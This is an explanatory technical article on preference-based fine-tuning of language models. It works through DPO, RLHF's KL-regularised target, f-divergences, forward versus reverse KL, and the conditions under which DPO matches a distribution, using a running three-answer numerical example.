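# Distribution-matching and pairwise losses in preference fine-tuning of language models

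## What are preference losses, and what does it mean to match a distribution?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the model towards answers like the ones picked by minimising a function called a preference loss. The best-known preference loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. Researchers present other losses as fitting the model to a probability distribution over answers, and measure the fit with tools from statistics such as f-divergences, optimal transport and sampling in proportion to reward. The pairwise and distribution-matching descriptions overlap more than their names suggest.

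### Answers, pairs and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the complete answer:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Given a prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over whole answers y, the view taken in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The policy, π, is the model being trained. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. It has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, too many to sum over.

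A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. In the usual recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both answers and a human labeller chooses. Labellers often disagree: Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two prominent projects. The standard statistical model of such data, the Bradley-Terry model, accordingly treats each choice as partly random. Every answer has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality, and

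P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, give an equivalent picture, in which the labeller adds independent random noise of a particular shape (Gumbel noise) to each reward and picks the larger total. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices as they were.

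In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 1.1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer B to A only 52.5% of the time, but they prefer A to C 73% of the time and B to C 75% of the time.

### The target of KL-regularised reward maximisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, first fits a reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry formula, then trains the policy to produce answers with high reward. If expected reward were the whole objective, the best policy would give B every time, even though B beats A by only 0.1. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a policy that fully maximises a perfect reward puts all its probability on the top answer, so this collapse is not caused by a faulty reward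 or poor exploration.

The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the reference model. Its measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), with y drawn from π.

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's answers.

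This problem has an exact solution, and getting there takes only a few lines. Writing out the KL term puts everything inside one average over answers from the policy:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))].

Maximising this is the same as minimising it after division by −β, and since r/β = log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

E[log(π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and define

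q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Now q is a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimise equals KL(π‖q) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x). The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π = q, so q is the unique best policy. This target distribution is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
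| Target at β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | almost 0 |

At β = 1 the three weights are 0.5 × e¹ ≈ 1.359, 0.3 × e¹·¹ ≈ 0.901 and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2. They sum to Z ≈ 2.460, and dividing each weight by Z gives the third row. A stays ahead of B despite its lower reward because the reference model gives A a higher probability, and a reward difference of 0.1 is too small to offset that. At β = 0.1 the same difference is ten times as large in the exponent, so B overtakes A.

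The normalising constant cancels in the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, which leaves q(B)/q(A) = (0.3/0.5) × exp(0.1/β). The exponential factor is 1.1 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to this exponential dependence. Because of it, a policy can match its target perfectly and still give one answer nearly every time. In principle the penalty spreads out the target distribution, but how far depends on β and on the scale of the rewards.

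Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the target is the posterior. On this reading, alignment splits into two problems, choosing a target and approximating it. The target may misrepresent what people want, or the policy may end up far from a good target.

### From the target to the DPO loss

RLHF approaches the target by reinforcement learning, which requires a separate reward model and fresh samples from the policy throughout training. DPO avoids both by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the definition of q and solving for the reward gives

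r(x, y) = β log(q(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is β times the log-ratio, the logarithm of an answer's probability under one model divided by its probability under the reference model. The second is the troublesome one, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only reward differences, and both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. In the exponential form of the model, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, writes it out, every term in the numerator and the denominator carries the same factor Z(x)^β, and the factor cancels. What remains is

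P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β [log(q(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(q(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

The difference in square brackets is the margin. The last step is to put the trainable policy π where the unknown q stands, and to choose π so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × margin), averaged over the pairs in the data.

This is ordinary logistic regression with β times the policy's log-ratio serving as the reward. In the three-answer example at β = 1, a policy equal to the target has log-ratios of about 0.10, 0.20 and −0.90. Adding log Z ≈ 0.90 to each recovers the rewards 1.0, 1.1 and 0. The added term cancels in the margin of B over A, which is 0.1 either way, so DPO never has to compute Z.

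Leaving Z out loses no generality, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They also prove that each family of such rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π₀), as long as the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability.

A gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β σ(−β × margin). At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and σ is one half. The weight is larger for pairs that the policy puts in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin of a correctly ordered pair grows (σ is below 0.05 once β × margin passes 3). When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise one log-probability and lower the other without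 this weighting, it answered summarisation prompts with the word "when" over and over.

β varies with the task. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the target distribution unchanged.

### Measuring the difference between two distributions

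KL divergence is one member of a large family. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between distributions p and q is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)),

an average, over answers from q, of a cost that depends only on the probability ratio u = p(y)/q(y). Where the two distributions agree, u = 1 and the cost is zero. (If p gives answers that q never gives, the formula needs an extra term, which can be infinite.) Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, and Wang and colleagues tabulate the common choices of f. The table below takes p to be the policy and q the target. Its last column gives each divergence when the policy is still the reference model of the example and the target is the one at β = 1.

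| Divergence | f(u) | Policy never gives an answer that the target gives | Policy gives an answer that the target never gives | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log u | infinite | finite | 0.055 |
| Reverse KL | u log u | finite | infinite | 0.070 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | finite | finite | 0.030 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | finite | infinite | 0.190 |

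The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two. The f shown gives twice its usual value, but this constant factor does not change where the minimum is. Chi-squared squares the deviation of the ratio from 1, and most of its 0.190 comes from answer C, which the reference model gives about two and a half times as often as the target does. The values in the last column are on different scales, so a smaller value does not mean a divergence is easier to minimise.

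All f-divergences ignore what the answers contain. If A and B were paraphrases of one another, no number in the table would change. Optimal transport takes similarity into account. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth to reshape into the other, at a price for each move, and looks for the cheapest plan. When the price is the distance d between the old place and the new one, the minimum cost is the Wasserstein distance:

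W(p, q) = min E[d(y, y′)], over all ways of pairing answers y from p with answers y′ from q.

Each such pairing must use up exactly the probability that p and q assign to every answer. Suppose that C lies at distance 1 from both other answers. Getting from the reference model to the target at β = 0.1 requires moving 0.20 of probability from C to B and 0.12 from A to B. If A and B are near-paraphrases at distance 0.1, the cost is 0.20 + 0.012 = 0.212. If A and B are also at distance 1, the cost is 0.32. Somebody must supply a sensible distance between texts. The problem is much easier for plain numbers. With a convex cost on the difference between two numbers, the lowest-cost plan pairs the smallest value in one set with the smallest in the other, the second smallest with the second smallest and so on, so the computation reduces to sorting.

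### Forward and reverse KL on a target with two peaks

KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of the debate over distribution matching is about which distribution comes first. Forward KL, KL(target‖policy), is an average over answers from the target, while reverse KL, KL(policy‖target), is an average over answers from the policy. When KL is used as a penalty, the reference model replaces the target, so reverse KL becomes KL(policy‖reference model), the term in the RLHF objective.

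In the textbook example, the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1, and the policy can only be a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both of the target's peaks, or modes, but is highest at the midpoint, where the target has almost no probability. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve that covers only one peak. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering (or mass-covering) and the second mode-seeking.

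The difference between forward and reverse KL follows from their formulas. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, notes that if the target gives an answer positive probability and the policy's probability for it shrinks to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while the answer's contribution to reverse KL goes to zero.

Reverse KL gives a finite penalty to a policy that collapses onto one mode, so the paper's conclusion that this can happen "without penalty" is too strong. Probability taken from one answer has to go to another, so a policy that drops answers has a reverse KL of at least −log of the target probability on the answers it keeps. A policy that gives only A has a reverse KL of 0.59 from the example's target at β = 1, and dropping one of two equal peaks gives a reverse KL of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Forward KL is infinite in both cases.

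*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if forward KL is below δ, no answer's probability differs from its target by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for reverse KL, so it is not a reason to prefer forward KL. When either divergence is close to zero, the policy is close to the target, and the direction matters mainly when the fit is poor.

Go and colleagues state that if some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the target exactly, every one of these divergences has its minimum there. If no setting does, the best policy can depend heavily on the divergence. Even when an exact match is possible, some divergences may be easier for gradient descent to minimise. A large language model can represent many modes at once, so the single bell curve exaggerates its limits, but it is hard to know how closely a real model can match its target.

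Researchers also disagree about which behaviour is desirable. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, favour mode-seeking because a policy spread between the peaks produces answers that are improbable under the target. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also cites evidence that mode-seeking often performs better. Wang and colleagues worry that mode-seeking reduces variety. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a counterintuitive case in which the policy already has an old mode and a new one. Fitting by forward KL can then pull probability away from the old mode, while reverse KL moves the new mode towards the target and leaves the old one in place.

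Papers differ on which KL divergence they call "forward" and which "reverse". *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes its divergences with the policy first and uses "reverse KL" for the generator −log u, which is KL(target‖policy). Ji and colleagues (EXO) call the same quantity "forward KL". The two papers therefore mean the same formula when *f-PO* describes DPO as the reverse KL case and Ji and colleagues describe it as the forward KL case. A footnote in *f-PO* acknowledges that its order of arguments departs from convention. With any paper, it is safest to check which distribution comes first inside the brackets.

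### Three places to put a divergence

A second source of confusion is that papers can use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" in the same sense but still associate DPO with different ones. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* associates DPO with reverse KL, referring to the penalty in the objective from which DPO derives. Ji and colleagues associate it with forward KL, referring to the way DPO fits the policy to its target.

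A divergence can be the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model, and changing this penalty changes the target. The formula π₀ exp(r/β)/Z is the optimum only for a reverse KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' method, f-DPO, changes the penalty in this way. Intuitions about mode covering and mode seeking do not carry over directly to the choice of penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues find that a forward KL penalty yields a different target, which need not cover all the good answers, and that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL.

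A divergence can instead measure how well the policy fits a fixed target. The reward, the reference model and β determine this target, which is the optimal distribution, and the divergence determines how heavily training penalises each kind of mismatch. f-PO and EXO use divergences this way. If the policy were flexible enough to match the target and optimisation were perfect, the choice of divergence would not affect the final model.

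Finally, the comparison can be between sets of scores rather than distributions over answers. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) collect the log-ratios of preferred answers and those of rejected answers. They train the policy towards stochastic dominance, meaning that every quantile of the preferred set is at least as high as the same quantile of the rejected set. "Distributional" in the title refers to the distribution of these scores. A rise in an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 gives the same log-ratio as a rise from 0.0005 to 0.00055, so two policies can have identical scores on the training answers and still differ greatly in how often they give each kind of answer.

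## Does DPO already match a distribution?

With unlimited preference data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the target distribution, π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, which is also the optimum of RLHF. The proof relies on conditions that real datasets and models do not meet.

### The proof for unlimited data

Suppose that a great many labellers compare the answers y₁ and y₂, and that a fraction p of them choose y₁. Through the DPO formula, a policy predicts the fraction p̂ = σ(β × margin), where the margin is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. The average loss on this pair is

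−p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂).

This is the cross-entropy between the true and the predicted preference rates. It equals the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change, plus KL(p‖p̂), which is zero only when p̂ = p. The best margin for the pair is therefore log(p/(1 − p))/β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log(p/(1 − p)) is the reward difference, so the best margin is (r₁ − r₂)/β.

The target has this margin on every pair, because its log-ratio is r/β − log Z and log Z cancels when one answer's log-ratio is subtracted from the other's. The target therefore minimises the loss on all pairs at once, however often each pair appears. If comparisons link all the answers, directly or through a chain, it is the only policy that does so, because the margins then determine the ratio between any two answers' probabilities, and the probabilities must sum to one.

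In the three-answer example, labellers choose A over B 47.5% of the time, A over C 73.1% and B over C 75.0%. At β = 1, the best margins for these rates are −0.1, 1.0 and 1.1. The margin for A over B gives π(A)/π(B) = (0.5/0.3) × e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 1.51, and the margin for A over C gives π(A)/π(C) = (0.5/0.2) × e¹ ≈ 6.80. The only policy with both ratios assigns 0.55 to A, 0.37 to B and 0.08 to C, which is the target at β = 1. The calculation uses neither the rewards nor Z. If the three pairs are equally common, the average loss at this optimum is 0.612, against 0.693 for the untrained policy. Nearly all of the loss comes from disagreement among labellers, so a training loss far below 0.612 would mean that the policy was fitting individual labels.

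Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove a more general version. They describe a labeller by an implicit preference distribution p*, and assume the labeller chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability p*(y₁)/(p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with log p* as the reward. In the example, p* is 0.40, 0.45, 0.15. If every pair can occur in the data, a reward model that minimises the pairwise loss has exp(r) proportional to p*. A policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to π₀ × p*^(1/β), so DPO does not reproduce the labellers' distribution, but multiplies the reference model by a sharpened or flattened copy of p*.

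To check the formula, they simulated a labeller whose p* had two peaks on a line and used DPO to tune a model that started with a single broad peak. At β = 1, 4 and 16, the tuned model's distribution agreed with the predicted product. They also point out another reading of the same data, in which labellers judge how much an answer improves on what the reference model would be expected to write. Under that reading, the DPO optimum is p* itself. The choices alone cannot show which reading is right.

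*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem as an equivalence between maximising the likelihood of the preferences and minimising the KL divergence from p* to the distribution proportional to exp(r). Its proof, reproduced from Dumoulin and colleagues, shows that both divergences reach zero together, but not that the two losses agree anywhere else.

Won and colleagues add a uniqueness result. If the true reward is β times the target's log-ratio, then β log(π/π₀), up to a constant, is the only form of reward for which preference training recovers the target. They construct preference pairs without a labeller by drawing the preferred answer from π₀ and the rejected one from a distribution proportional to π₀ × (π₀/target)^β, which in the example at β = 1 is 0.38, 0.21, 0.41. The resulting preference rates are again 47.5%, 73.1% and 75.0%. On synthetic data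 of this kind, DPO came closer to the target than four rival losses. However, the data satisfied the theorem's condition by design, and building such data requires knowing the target in advance.

### Reverse KL in RLHF, forward KL in DPO

RLHF and DPO share an optimum but approach it differently. The derivation of the target showed that the RLHF objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖q), where q is the target, so RLHF minimises reverse KL. At β = 1, the reference model in the example has an expected reward of 0.83 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.83. The target's objective is log Z ≈ 0.90, and the gap of 0.07 is the reverse KL between the two. A policy that always gives B has a reward of 1.1 and a penalty of 1.20, which puts its objective 1.00 below the target's.

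Korbak and colleagues identify this as variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member closest in reverse KL. They argue that RLHF works more because of the matching than because of the reward maximisation. Reward maximisation without a KL term collapses, while an earlier method that minimised forward KL, and so was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, obtained comparable results. Korbak (2024) concludes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. A target distribution need not come from a reward. For example, one could delete every answer that contains a swear word and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of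 the KL from the reference model during training, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

Ji and colleagues show that DPO is related to the other direction, forward KL. Their argument starts from a generalised DPO loss, in which K answers to each prompt come from the reference model. Each answer has a label weight proportional to exp(r/β) and a predicted weight proportional to π/π₀, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights. As K grows, weighting samples from π₀ by exp(r/β) has the same effect as sampling from the target. The average of π/π₀ over samples from π₀ tends to 1, so the normalising term in the predicted weights becomes a constant. What remains is the average of −log π over answers from the target, which is KL(target‖policy) plus a constant. (Ordinary DPO multiplies the log-ratio by β instead of dividing the reward by it. The divergence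 then compares slightly different distributions, but the optimal policy is the same.)

The theorem covers infinitely many answers per prompt and graded labels. Ordinary DPO has two answers and one winner. With accurate preference rates, its loss is still a forward KL, but between true and predicted choices within a pair, and this can disagree with forward KL between whole distributions. Compare two imperfect policies in the example, with the three pairs equally common and β = 1:

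| Policy (A, B, C) | Excess DPO loss | Forward KL from target | Reverse KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59, 0.39, 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| 0.36, 0.56, 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The lower policy scores better on the DPO loss, but the upper one scores better on either KL divergence. Answer C appears in two of the three pairs, so an error on C raises the DPO loss a lot even though C is rare under the target. The claim that DPO minimises forward KL therefore holds in the limit but is only a loose guide to training on pairs.

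It is also compatible with DPO's reverse KL penalty, which helps define the target distribution but not how the model is fitted to it. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term, and the penalty appears only as the division by π₀ inside the log-ratio. The two roles are easy to confuse because RLHF uses reverse KL for both the penalty and the fit.

### One label per pair

Preference datasets usually hold a single label for each pair, so the observed preference rate p is 1 and the best margin, log(p/(1 − p))/β, is infinite. If the one labeller who compared A and B happened to choose B, the loss keeps falling as π(A)/π(B) goes to zero. This happens for every positive β, so β no longer limits where training ends up, although it should keep the policy near the reference model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues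 in which DPO's implied rewards drift towards infinity, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability.

In theory, a reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem. But the rewards it actually learns are finite, and RLHF applies a separate KL penalty when training the policy on them.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 as a remedy. According to Dumoulin and colleagues, IPO is meant to make the KL regularisation more effective when labellers' preferences are deterministic. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (margin − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at a finite margin. If a fraction p of labellers choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest at a margin of (p − ½)/β.

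| Preference rate p | β × best margin, DPO | β × best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

The drawback is that IPO targets a different distribution. A unanimous preference moves the policy barely further than a 99% preference does, and all the margins are much smaller at the same β. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the IPO margins are also inconsistent with each other. In the example, they are −0.025 for A over B, 0.231 for A over C and 0.250 for B over C, but the first two imply 0.256 for the third. No policy can match all three, so the result depends slightly on how often each pair appears.

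One-sided labels are less damaging than the infinite margin suggests, because each label is still an unbiased sample of the true preference rate. If a thousand similar prompts have similar pairs of answers, and the network cannot fit them separately, their labels average out and the fitted margin stays finite. The margin starts to grow without limit when the network has enough capacity and training time to memorise individual pairs.

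### Answers that nobody compared

If labellers compare only A and B, the DPO loss fixes π(A)/π(B) at 1.51 but doesn't constrain π(C). A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.55, 0.37, 0.08) then has practically the same loss as one that gives them (0.006, 0.004, 0.990). The loss can also be low when both answers in a pair have lost probability to answers outside the data.

Yang and colleagues formally require that the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph, and they expect datasets with reasonable coverage to meet this requirement. Read literally, the requirement is never met by a dataset with one pair per prompt, which connects only two of roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ answers. Won and colleagues list coverage and generalisation from training data to new data among the limitations of their theory. Most of the policy depends on how the network generalises from one pair to the remaining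 answers, which the equivalence theorem does not cover.

RLHF must also extrapolate, since its reward model has to score answers that no labeller has seen. But RLHF's KL penalty applies to every answer the policy gives. Moving 99% of the probability to C would incur a penalty of about 1.5β in RLHF but would not increase the DPO loss.

### Labellers with different tastes

The proof also assumes that all the choices reflect one reward. Dumoulin and colleagues give the example of two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. If their choices are pooled without recording who made them, the fitted model produces lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Their strong but opposite preferences average out to choice rates near 50%, and a single reward can fit those rates only by scoring the options about equally.

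The effect also appeared in a small language model. One simulated labeller favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens and another favoured 30 to 50 tokens. After training on their mixed choices, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either labeller's own model did. When a single simulated labeller liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model produced both. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two labellers in the coffee example without being told who made each choice, but the same approach failed on the language model. More data of the same kind would not help, because the preference rates themselves do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

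### Targets outside the model's reach

Even perfect preference rates cannot take a policy to a target that it cannot represent. Ji and colleagues cite a proof, based on complexity theory, that models which write one token at a time cannot capture every distribution of the form π₀ exp(r/β)/Z. Suppose that the policy in the example can only give B and C equal probability. At β = 1, the best available policy then depends on the loss:

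| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (out of reach) | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Forward KL | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO, pairs sampled from the reference model | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

DPO's solution now depends on which pairs the dataset contains, which did not matter when the policy could match the target. If all pairs are equally common, DPO's solution is closer to the reverse KL solution than to the forward KL one. The example is artificial, but it is a reason to be careful with predictions based only on classifying DPO as a forward KL method.

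### Is the equivalence conditional on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues argue for a further restriction. Their theorem says that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Since the optimum satisfies

log(q(y⁺)/q(y⁻)) = log(π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)) + (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β,

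the condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the reward difference can make up.

The three-answer example is a counterexample. Most labellers prefer B to A, but the optimum at β = 1 ranks A first, so the condition fails even though DPO reached this optimum using the true preference rates.

The flaw is in the "only if" half of the proof. The argument there is that moving some probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, starting at the RLHF optimum, lowers the DPO loss. This is correct if every label favours the same answer. But suppose 47.5% of labellers prefer A and the rest prefer B. Raising the margin of B over A from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the loss on the label "B is better" from 0.644 to 0.437, but it raises the average loss over all labels from 0.692 to 0.722. The proof is in effect repeating the earlier argument about one-sided labels.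 It also never uses the theorem's condition, so the same calculation would show that the methods differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. According to one of the paper's own appendices, the algebra linking reward and policy is valid whichever answer the optimum ranks first.

The condition concerns a different goal, which is for the trained policy to give the preferred answer more probability than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF does not guarantee this either. They found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. That average corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers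 would choose almost at random. The rewards were probably on a different scale, and larger reward differences would lower the violation rate.

It is also doubtful that this goal is sensible for long texts. Every additional token lowers an answer's probability, so the gap partly measures length. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model only on long sentences, then applied the Bradley-Terry rule to the probabilities it assigned to individual sentences. The rule favoured short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time, although such a model hardly ever writes short ones. Comparing the probabilities of two particular texts is therefore a poor way to tell what a model usually produces.

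To enforce the ranking, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO). It adds to the RLHF objective a bonus, with strength γ, for the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected answers. After an approximation, the loss becomes

−log σ(β × margin − γ[1/π₀(y⁺|x) + 1/π₀(y⁻|x)]),

so a pair must reach a larger margin before its gradient fades. This is a deliberate change of target. The formula is hard to take literally for whole answers: if each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.37, then 1/π₀ is around 10⁴³. The experiments, which used γ = 0.25, presumably rescaled the probabilities in some way.

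CPO did somewhat better than DPO in their tests, which used an AI judge to compare answers with those of a baseline model. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO and 28.9% for DPO. The gap widened when they first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. CPO's length-adjusted win rates were then 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, against 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO.

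These results support the practical warning that a poor reference model limits DPO. They do not show that DPO departs from RLHF, because the target π₀ exp(r/β)/Z gets worse along with π₀, and RLHF with the same β would have the same target. Testing the theorem would require an RLHF run from the damaged reference model, which the published comparisons do not include. In another experiment, the same researchers ran DPO with the reference model's log-probability gap set to zero wherever it was negative, which directly removes the supposed cause of the failure. This version reached a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, which suggests that CPO's advantage comes from something other than the ranking condition.

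## What changes when the penalty for leaving the reference model is not KL?

The log-ratio in the DPO loss comes from the reverse KL penalty. Wang and colleagues worked out what replaces the log-ratio under a range of other f-divergences. Their method, f-DPO, is still logistic regression on preference pairs, but it applies a different function to the probability ratio instead of the logarithm.

### Deriving the f-DPO loss

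Write u for the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). For each prompt, the objective is now

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D_f(π‖π₀), with y drawn from π.

Giving answer y slightly more probability raises the expected reward at a rate of r(x, y) and the penalty at a rate of β f′(u), where f′ is the slope of f. At the best policy, the difference between these two rates must be the same for every answer with positive probability. If it were larger for A than for B, moving some probability from B to A would improve the objective. Calling the common value λ(x) and rearranging gives

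r(x, y) = β f′(u) + λ(x).

Both answers in a pair share the same λ(x), so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model just as β log Z(x) did:

f-DPO loss = −log σ(β f′(u⁺) − β f′(u⁻)), averaged over the pairs in the data,

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, the ones cancel as well, and the loss is DPO's.

This argument covers only answers with positive probability. If the best policy drops an answer, that answer's reward can be lower than the formula implies, by an unknown amount. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the reference model give every answer nonzero probability, that f′ be invertible, and that zero lie outside the domain of f′. For the divergences that qualify, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u goes to zero. As an answer's probability approaches zero, the penalty per unit of probability removed grows past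 any finite gain in reward, so the best policy gives every answer some probability.

Chi-squared fails because its slope at zero is finite, at −2. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.53, 0.47 and exactly 0. The formula then implies a reward difference of 0.21 between A and C, but the true difference is 1. Total variation, f(u) = ½|u − 1|, also has a finite slope at zero, since its slope is −½ everywhere below u = 1 and ½ above it. That slope isn't invertible either, because it depends only on whether an answer has gained or lost probability.

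### How the penalty changes the loss and the optimum

Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. Reverse KL gives a reward gap of log 2 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.39, forward KL gives −1/2 + 1/0.5 = 1.5, and Jensen-Shannon gives log(4/3) − log(2/3) ≈ 0.69, all multiplied by β. The functions differ much more when one of the two ratios is extreme:

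| Penalty | f′(u), up to a constant | Gap at u⁺ = 2, u⁻ = 0.5 | Gap at u⁺ = 20, u⁻ = 0.5 | Gap at u⁺ = 2, u⁻ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u | 1.39 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.69 | 1.05 | 2.64 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 1.50 | 1.95 | 19.50 |

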